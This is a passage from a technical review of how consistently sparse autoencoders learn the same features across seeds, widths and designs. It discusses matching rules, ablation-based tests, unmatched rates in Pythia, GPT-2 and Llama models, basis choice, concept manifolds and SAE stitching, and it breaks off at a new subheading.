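For two features with a decoder cosine of $c = 0.95$ and equal strength ($r = 1$), the layer error depends on how closely their activations agree. If $\rho = 0.95$, the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.195$, which passes at a threshold of 0.25. If $\rho$ is only 0.60, the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.86$, which is nearly as high as the error from a partner that does nothing.

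The formula also shows why a threshold of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features fire on exactly the same tokens. In Li's development setting, the thresholds that best predicted the test were 0.96 for the decoder cosine, far above the usual 0.7, and 0.71 for the encoder cosine.

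Both methods predict the ablation test well. Li mispredicted 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting with the two cosine thresholds, and 23 to 34 with the layer error. Li thought of the layer error only after seeing the results, but it also did better than the thresholds on new images and on a new sample of features. On the new images, a threshold on $\rho$ alone was about as accurate as the full formula at layer 6 of DINOv2, with 41 wrong predictions against 42, but it was clearly worse in the other two settings. Once one-to-one assignment has paired features by direction, most of the remaining uncertainty seems to be about when they fire.

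The layer error is quick to compute, taking 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, against about 1.1 seconds for the ablation test. But it can't detect differences that arise in later layers. One pair at layer 11 of DINOv2 had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Li recommends screening pairs by layer error and running the full test where the final effect matters.

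Nobody has yet run this test on a language model, and Li's SAEs are small. The test also measures whether removing each of two features has the same effect, which is not quite the same as whether they represent the same concept. Li tried to check this by naming features after the objects in the photographs, but more than 90% of the sampled features didn't correspond to any labelled object.

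## How many features go unmatched when the model is the same

Features that go unmatched between two SAEs of the same model can't reflect a difference between models. Their share is the same-model unmatched rate. A comparison of two different models would leave about this share unmatched even if both models had the same features. Published rates range from under 10% to over 95%, depending on the SAEs and the rule for counting a match.

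### Changing only the seed

In the best-known measurement, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training text. Every SAE received the same tokens in the same order, and only the random initial weights differed. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features under a strict rule that requires the encoder and decoder assignments to agree and both cosines to reach 0.7, which left 58% unmatched.

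SAEs with 131,072 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Both the model and the width changed between these two measurements, so we can't tell from them which one caused the drop.

The cosine similarities of the Pythia pairs form two groups, one high and one low. A slightly different threshold would change the 42% figure, but the low group would still be unmatched.

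A feature that is missing from one other SAE might still appear in a third, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all nine with each other. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each SAE, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would go unmatched in all eight. Some features must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the 65% of features with at least one match reappear, on average, in about 65% of the other SAEs ($0.42/0.65 \approx 0.65$).

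More seeds may never bring the 35% down to zero. As Paulo and Belrose added seeds, the share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. But the data came from only nine SAEs, so the curve may not reliably predict the share for a hundred.

### Many unmatched features have clear descriptions

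To check whether the unmatched features are just noise, Paulo and Belrose gave 40 text samples for each feature to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which wrote a short description of the feature. The model then used the description to guess which of 200 other samples activate the feature. The score is the fraction of correct guesses, and chance is 0.5 because half of the samples activate the feature. The average score was 0.72, and half of all features scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

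Features found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored high. One feature fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.10 to it and fires on single characters inside longer words. Another feature, which scored 0.91, fires on "the" and other common words in formal legal text. Its partner has a similarity of 0.27 to it and fires on punctuation and short connecting words.

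Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for their contrast, so the pairs don't show how common such features are. A good score is also weak evidence that the model uses a feature, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones. Still, a researcher couldn't identify the seed-dependent features from their descriptions.

Unmatched features can't be identified by how often they fire, either. The features that fired most often had matches in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none, but the pattern in between was irregular. Many unmatched features fired more often than the average feature shared by all nine SAEs.

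### Width, sparsity and training length

Paulo and Belrose also found that two SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features when they are wider or when more features are active per token, and a larger fraction when they train for longer. The overlap is about the same across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last layer. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs on MLP outputs overlap more than SAEs on the residual stream, but this isn't true of Pythia.

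Some of the effect of width may be an effect of training length. If $k$ features are active on each of $N$ tokens, a feature in an SAE of width $F$ is active $kN/F$ times on average. Doubling the width without adding data therefore halves the average number of examples each feature is trained on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a larger $k$ gives each feature more examples and still lowers the overlap.

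Larger language models also seem to have higher unmatched rates, although the evidence is confounded. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs from two seeds on several models and three kinds of text. They used one-to-one assignment on decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The percentages of shared features were:

| | Features per SAE | Learning rate | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
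|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 0.0002 | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14,336 | 0.0002 | 58 | 58 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18,432 | 0.0003 | 39 | 42 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18,432 | 0.0001 | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 0.00006 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

Among the Llama models, the shared fraction falls from 58% to about 10% even though the SAEs have similar widths. But Cho and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and raised the number of active features from 48 to 80. They trained the SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens instead of 100 million, which does little to offset a learning rate less than a third as high, so those SAEs may have been far from fully trained. Paulo and Belrose got 30% on a Llama model of the same size with a stricter matching rule and eight times as many features.

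The kind of text matters less than this in most cases. Cho and colleagues suspected that SAEs become unstable when their training text is unlike what the language model has learned to handle. So they had each model generate the training text for its own SAEs, starting from only the beginning-of-document marker. For Pythia-2.8B, SAEs trained on this text shared 29% of their features, compared with 22% for each of two instruction-and-answer datasets and 13% for a third, FLAN. For Pythia-1.4B, the share was 71% for the model's own text and for each of the first two datasets, and 61% for FLAN.

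In four of the five models in the table, however, the model's own text gave a lower shared fraction than both the Pile and FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Cho and colleagues think the generated text was too uniform, because its opening words covered only a small part of the vocabulary. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

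### How high can the agreement go?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They argue that well-chosen designs and settings can make SAEs highly consistent, and that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Despite the name, it is an average of absolute cosines between decoder directions after one-to-one assignment:

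$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left| \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}) \right|$$

One study trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80.

The share of features that match depends on how the cosines are distributed, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% are shared. If every pair of features had a cosine of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. If half had 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be the same, but only half would pass. Song and colleagues' breakdown of the cosines for one pair of TopK SAEs helps narrow the range. About 17% of the features had a cosine below 0.58 and so would fail at 0.7. For the average to still reach 0.80, at least about half of all the features must be above 0.7. The unmatched rate by decoder direction is therefore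 between 17% and roughly 50%.

That is lower than 58%, and the choice of measure probably doesn't account for the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, even the features whose encoder and decoder assignments agreed had an average similarity of only 0.72. Song and colleagues used SAEs with half as many features, at a different place in the model. Most importantly, they tried a range of settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. Their result is therefore close to the best these designs can do at this size, while Paulo and Belrose measured what a researcher gets from a standard recipe. The results are compatible, but the papers draw different conclusions from them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the model's features. Song and colleagues conclude that the instability is partly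 due to poor choices.

Rare features match poorly even in the tuned SAEs. Features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.84 for those that fired between 54 and 1,200 times and 0.96 for the few most frequent. A high average can therefore hide poor agreement on rare concepts, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to compare.

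Song and colleagues also had a language model write descriptions of the paired features and rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12. In these SAEs, a low cosine therefore usually means that the two features differ in meaning, not only in direction.

### More data brings more matches

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. The percentages of features shared with the reference were:

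| | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

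Reconstruction became good with far fewer activations than feature matching did. Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction on a scale where 0 means that replacing an activation with its reconstruction damages the model's predictions as much as setting it to zero, and 1 means no damage. The BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma scored on average 0.007 below the reference with 5 million activations and 0.002 below with 25 million. So an SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while sharing 2% of its features.

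Many of the unmatched features had partial matches. For the Qwen BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activations, 18% of features counted as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but 49% would have at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3.

These figures are imperfect measurements of the same-model unmatched rate. Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare the reference with a second SAE trained on 500 million activations from another seed, so we don't know how high the percentages could go. The SAEs may also have started from the same weights, which would make the match rates too high. In two of the three example pairs the paper prints, the paired features have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely with separate seeds.

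It is also unclear whether the amount of data or the length of training made the difference. According to the paper, every SAE had the same number of training steps and each selected activation was used once. These cannot both be true, because at the stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. Either explanation fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases the overlap.

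### ReLU or TopK?

These studies' results conflict on whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. They also cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs with fewer features shared more than 90% of them between seeds. The ReLU SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues also matched better at every amount of data. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly.

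On artificial data, the design that recovers features better also differs between studies. With 16 true features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, against 0.63 for ReLU. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. With 3,072 true features, both designs scored 0.98. With 6,144, ReLU scored 0.97 and TopK 0.81. With 12,288, ReLU fell to 0.37 and TopK to 0.18.

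So neither design is more stable in general. Near-duplicate and dead features may also distort the comparison, because duplicates of a common feature are easy to match and raise the score, while dead features lower it. On real activations, Choi and colleagues found many duplicated features in ReLU SAEs and, in some settings, many dead ones in TopK SAEs.

### When theory says that two SAEs must agree

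Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from sparse coding to show that, under three conditions, two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to the order and scale of the features. Both SAEs must reconstruct their data perfectly with exactly $k$ active features. If the decoder builds a vector from $k$ features, the encoder must be able to recover their activations from that vector. The data must also include a sufficiently varied set of examples. For a dictionary of $F$ features, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples exists. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with 3 active, and about $10^{200}$ for 16,384 features with 32 active. The guarantee does not apply to any real SAE, though far fewer examples may be enough in practice, since the SAEs with 16 features did well on 50,000.

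Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about the amount of data. Suppose one SAE trains on $N$ activations and another on a random fraction of them, such as 10%. As $N$ grows, the encoder and decoder directions of the two SAEs become identical after reordering, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Both SAEs minimise the same loss over the same distribution of activations.
2. As the samples grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over the whole distribution, for all possible weights at once.
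3. Training comes close to the lowest loss that is possible on its sample.
4. All weights with the lowest loss over the whole distribution give the same features apart from their order, and clearly different features give a clearly higher loss.

Random sampling satisfies condition 1 by design. Condition 2 plausibly holds in the long run, but meeting it for rare features may take a lot of data.

The other two conditions are doubtful. Condition 3 may fail because an SAE's loss has many local optima, where any small change to the weights makes the loss worse although better weights exist elsewhere, and training may end at one of them. Condition 4 may fail because several different dictionaries can do equally well, for instance when an SAE has more features than it needs and can use the extra ones in many ways.

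Paulo and Belrose's experiment is good evidence that at least one of these two conditions fails. Their SAEs were trained with the same loss on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain why 58% of the features went unmatched. Training may have stopped at different local optima, different dictionaries may fit the data about equally well, or both. Match rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and Gerasimov and colleagues needed a different kind of comparison to examine the second.

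### True features that an SAE misses

Researchers need artificial data to count the true features an SAE misses. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied when an SAE recovers all the features and when it merges those that fire together. He generated activations in 64 dimensions from 256 known directions, with an average of at most about eight active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own learned direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the true one.

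None of the 200 SAEs (20 seeds in each of ten settings) recovered all 256 true features, and none merged any two of them by the study's definition. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.4%) passed the threshold. The typical true feature had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest learned direction. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the activation's squared length.

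The reason is probably that the SAEs used far too many features at once. Their activations were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, or at least 75 active features on average. In a 64-dimensional space, that many directions can reconstruct almost anything, whether or not any of them is a true feature. Doubling the training time in the best-aligned setting with 256 learned features raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with the usual minibatch method across a wider range of settings, and again none recovered the full set. A third of those had only 128 features and could not have done so.

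All of Plascencia's runs used a single random set of true directions and a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, without the usual methods for reviving dead features. The threshold of 0.95 is also strict. Choi and colleagues got an average cosine of 0.98 from ReLU SAEs with the same ratio of true features to dimensions, although a smaller share of their features was active at once. Plascencia's result shows that an SAE can miss nearly all the true features while its reconstructions look excellent, but given these limits, it doesn't indicate how many features an SAE on a real language model misses.

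Two SAEs can also find the true features and still disagree. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with only 80 true ones. The best-matching learned features had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the PW-MCC between SAEs was only 0.77. Each SAE had 80 more features than it needed, and these extra features differed between seeds. When the SAEs had 80 features for 800 true ones, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. So we can't work out from the match rate alone how many true features either SAE has missed.

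### Training SAEs to be more consistent

Several groups have tried to lower the unmatched rate. Marks and colleagues trained two SAEs together and encouraged their features to align. This may produce better features, but a match between such SAEs is no longer evidence that independent training runs would find the same features. Fel and colleagues restricted each decoder direction to a weighted average of real activations. Song and colleagues note that this restriction may limit what the SAE can represent.

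Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder is part of the problem. It has to estimate all the feature activations in a single step, and its errors then affect how the dictionary changes during training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), does without an encoder:

1. For each activation vector, it keeps the dictionary fixed and searches step by step for a sparse set of feature activations that reconstructs the vector well.
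2. It recalculates the sizes of those activations without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. It keeps the activations fixed and updates the dictionary, with a penalty on features that fire together and point in similar directions.

Tests of the design covered GPT-2, Pythia-160M and two vision models, with three widths and three levels of sparsity each. The average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.84, 17.6% higher than the average of six other designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between the paired features' activations improved more, by 13.3% over the best alternative.

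On the vision model CLIP, ConSDL still left roughly a quarter of features unmatched, compared with two thirds for a ReLU SAE. About 9,000 of its 12,288 features had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their partners in two other SAEs, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. ConSDL also takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

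Their experiments also show that match rates can mislead when used as a target. Without the penalty on similar features, the average cosine on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-copies of others. Anyone who tunes an SAE for consistency should therefore also count duplicates.

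## Why a feature can lack a counterpart in the same model

When a feature has no match in another SAE of the same model, either the other SAE represents the same content with different directions, or it doesn't represent that content at all. The directions can differ because several bases fit the data equally well, because one SAE divides a concept more finely, or because a specific feature has taken over part of a general one. Content can be missing because the dictionary is too narrow, or because the feature is too rare or too weak for training to find it. (One-to-one assignment can also give a feature's close match to another feature, but this is rare at equal widths.)

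### Several sets of directions for one subspace

Suppose SAE A covers a three-dimensional part of activation space with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. SAE B covers the same part with

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

B's directions also have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The highest cosine between any feature of A and any feature of B is $2/3$, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

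Both SAEs still reconstruct the activation $(5, 2, 2)$ perfectly, A with feature activations of 5, 2 and 2, and B with 4, 4 and 1. Each uses three active features whose activations add up to 9, so even an L1 penalty doesn't separate them. On data like this, the loss is the same for both dictionaries.

A does better than B when A's features fire separately. A can reconstruct $(5, 0, 0)$ with one active feature, but B would need activations of $10/3$, $10/3$ and $-5/3$, and an SAE's activations can't be negative. Basis choice should therefore be most likely to leave features unmatched when they usually fire together.

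There are two ways to test whether basis choice explains an unmatched feature. One is to compare the subspaces that small groups of features span. The groups have to be small because a complete dictionary usually spans the whole activation space. The other is to predict the unmatched feature's activation from a weighted combination of the other SAE's features. In the example, $(2b_1 + 2b_2 - b_3)/3$ is exactly A's first direction, and the same weights turn B's activations of 4, 4 and 1 into A's activation of 5. Li's ablation study of vision models tried such combinations, but they produced good matches for very few of the weakly matched features. Basis choice of this simple kind therefore can't explain most of the unmatched features in those SAEs.

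### How often each feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues have the most detailed evidence that basis choice matters in a language model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and 64 active per token. Each SAE received the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For feature $i$ of a reference SAE, the reappearance rate is the share of the other $N = 95$ SAEs that contain a match:

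$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, $d_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in SAE $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of a feature's rate is at most about 0.05.

The average rate was about 0.75, which means that two of these SAEs share about 75% of their features and leave 25% unmatched. The paper calls a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting.)

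In a typical comparison, 25% of features go unmatched, and unstable features can account for only about 10 of those 25 percentage points. Most of the rest reappear in some SAEs but not in others. So a feature with no match in one other SAE will more likely than not reappear when more SAEs are compared.

Unstable features fired less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. A language model that wrote descriptions of the features used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. It used "phrase" for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones. For example, a typical unstable feature fires on words that contain "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations.

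Gerasimov and colleagues also set groups of features to zero and measured the effect. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency, which it more than does ($4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$). Removing the unstable features barely changed the variance explained and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Stable features are also more likely to have very high activations, so part of the difference in damage may come from activation strength.

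In another experiment, they pooled features from many runs, built new SAEs from them and trained these briefly. The SAEs built from the features that reappeared most often explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Those built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than SAEs that started from random weights. Unstable features still have some use, though, because some of the features that reappeared most often moved towards less reproducible directions during the brief training.

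### Do unstable features share a subspace?

The unstable features of different SAEs seem to lie in roughly the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on another. They also found that the main dimensions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as for its own.

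However, this region is large. Its effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to minor ones, is about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. A random direction in the residual stream would have more than half of its squared length inside a 450-dimensional subspace, so lying in the shared region is weak evidence that two unstable features carry the same content. Two SAEs could also share the region just because activations vary more along some directions than others.

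Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace can produce unstable features by generating activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, with eight active at a time. They drew 80 of the directions freely and put the other 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The subspace these features covered was more similar between seeds than expected by chance.

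The rate of 0.25 is surprisingly low if the SAEs only learned different directions within the plane. Any two directions in a plane that are less than 45 degrees apart have a cosine above 0.7, so four evenly spread features would be enough to match every direction in it. Either the learned features lie partly outside the plane, or very few of them lie in it. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs fail to reproduce true features that crowd into a small subspace, but not that they find the right subspace and only rotate the directions inside it. The paper also cautions that basis choice may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

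### Sparsity and SAE design

If basis choice depends on features firing together, instability should increase with the number of active features, and in TopK SAEs it does. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
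| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

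HierarchicalTopK trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity at once.

The paper describes a trade-off in which ReLU SAEs are more stable but less accurate at similar numbers of active features. The table shows that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can also be more stable than TopK SAEs at similar accuracy. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and has about a ninth as many unstable features. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features is as accurate as the TopK SAE with 80 and has a third as many unstable features. Much of the instability in the main experiment therefore seems specific to TopK and BatchTopK.

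### Why these rates look better than Paulo and Belrose's

Paulo and Belrose found that 58% of features had no match between two SAEs on Pythia-160M. The comparable figure for GPT-2 is 25% rather than 10%, because the 10% counts only unstable features, which go unmatched in almost every comparison. The remaining gap between 58% and 25% could have several causes.

The first is the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compare decoder directions only, which is looser than Paulo and Belrose's rule.

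The unstable share also varies by layer. In GPT-2, it falls from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose also used the output of an MLP block rather than the residual stream.

Width is a weaker explanation because its effect isn't consistent. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

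Both papers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, which allows the closest comparison. At layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features were stable, each reappearing at least 95% of the time. The average reappearance rate across all features must therefore be at least 54%, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The rates differ most likely because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule and trained their SAEs at a different place in the model.

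### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts don't have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents continuous quantities. Activations for the days of the week form a circle, which takes two dimensions, and activations for years form a helix, which takes three. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, so the shapes affect the model's output.

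An SAE can represent a curve by *capturing* it with a small, fixed group of features that spans the subspace containing it, or by *tiling* it with features that each respond to one stretch. Both allow good reconstruction, and there are many ways to tile the curve.

For example, suppose SAE A has seven features for the days, spaced evenly around a circle at intervals of about 51 degrees. SAE B covers the same circle with three features 120 degrees apart, the first of which points at Monday. The angles from A's features to the nearest feature of B are:

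| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 51° | 17° | 34° | 34° | 17° | 51° |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

At a threshold of 0.7, Tuesday and Sunday are unmatched, although B can reconstruct both days exactly by combining two features. One-to-one assignment would leave at least four days unmatched.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of capture and tiling, which they call dilution. The SAEs used many overlapping features for each curve, far more than the number of dimensions it occupies. On the curve for calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade.

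They also compared SAEs with each other. Decoder directions and feature activations on random text agreed only weakly, but activations on inputs from a single curve, such as the days, agreed strongly. They conclude that different SAEs preserve the same shape with different features.

This is good evidence that unmatched features can carry shared content, but the strong agreement is less surprising than it sounds. According to the paper, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so two good SAEs should produce similar geometry for the days of the week, whatever their features are. The two SAEs compared also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone.

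A researcher can test for tiling by varying the concept and plotting which features respond at each value, but this requires knowing the concept in advance. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups without labels by checking which features fire together and which tend not to. These patterns separated the features for colours, days and temperature more clearly than decoder cosines did, though with only three features for each concept.

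### Wider dictionaries split features and find new ones

When a wider SAE splits a feature, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry", the more specific features may have no match. Chanin and colleagues also found separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lowercase l.

Whether the narrow features still match the broad one depends on how similar they are. If $n$ narrow features all have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other and the broad feature points in their average direction, its cosine with each of them is

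$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

For seven features with $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.76, so all seven match the broad feature. With $\rho = 0.3$ it is 0.63, and none match. A reply to *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) describes a real case in which a weekday feature in an SAE with 768 features splits into individual days in an SAE with 49,152. The weekday feature's direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions.

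Chanin and colleagues detect a split by training a classifier on one SAE feature and then on two. They count the concept as split if the second feature raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03.

#### SAE stitching

A wide SAE can also learn features that a narrow one lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses a method called SAE stitching to distinguish these from features whose content the narrow SAE already has. The method inserts a feature from the wide SAE into the narrow one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the feature adds something new. If the narrow SAE already has the content, the combined SAE reconstructs it twice and the error rises.

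A short calculation shows where the line falls. Let $r_t$ be the part of the activation at token $t$ that the narrow SAE fails to reconstruct. Inserting a feature with direction $d$ and activations $z_t$ changes the total squared error by

$$\sum_t \lVert r_t - z_t d \rVert^2 - \sum_t \lVert r_t \rVert^2 = \sum_t z_t^2 - 2 \sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot r_t)$$

Inserting a new feature into the narrow SAE lowers the reconstruction error if, on average, more than half of that feature's contribution is missing from the narrow SAE's reconstruction. Suppose the narrow SAE has a single similar feature, whose cosine similarity with the new one is $c$, and that it fires on the same tokens at the strength that minimizes reconstruction error. That feature supplies a share $c^2$ of the contribution, so inserting the new one helps only if $c^2 < 1/2$, or $c < 0.71$, which is almost exactly the usual threshold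 of 0.7.

The measured turning point was close to this. Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 features of one GPT-2 SAE into another with 768 features, one at a time:

| Highest cosine with the narrow SAE | Inserting it lowers the error | Inserting it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all of the 657 unmatched features added something that the narrow SAE lacked. Inserting all of them lowered the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match between SAEs of the same size, so most of the 657 were unmatched because of the difference in width.

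One unmatched feature in the wide SAE fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrow SAE are a feature for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine similarity 0.35) and one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30). The narrow SAE's error is 0.48 higher than the wide SAE's on tokens where the "make sure" feature is inactive and 0.77 higher where it is active, so the narrow SAE lacks part of this content.

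The threshold of 0.7 doesn't carry over to every model. When Leask and colleagues inserted features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 32,768 features into one with 16,384, the turning point was about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, many features with cosines between 0.4 and 0.7 would count as unmatched even though the smaller SAE already had their content. One possible reason is that several features, each only loosely similar, together supply more than half of the contribution.

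#### New features made from old ones

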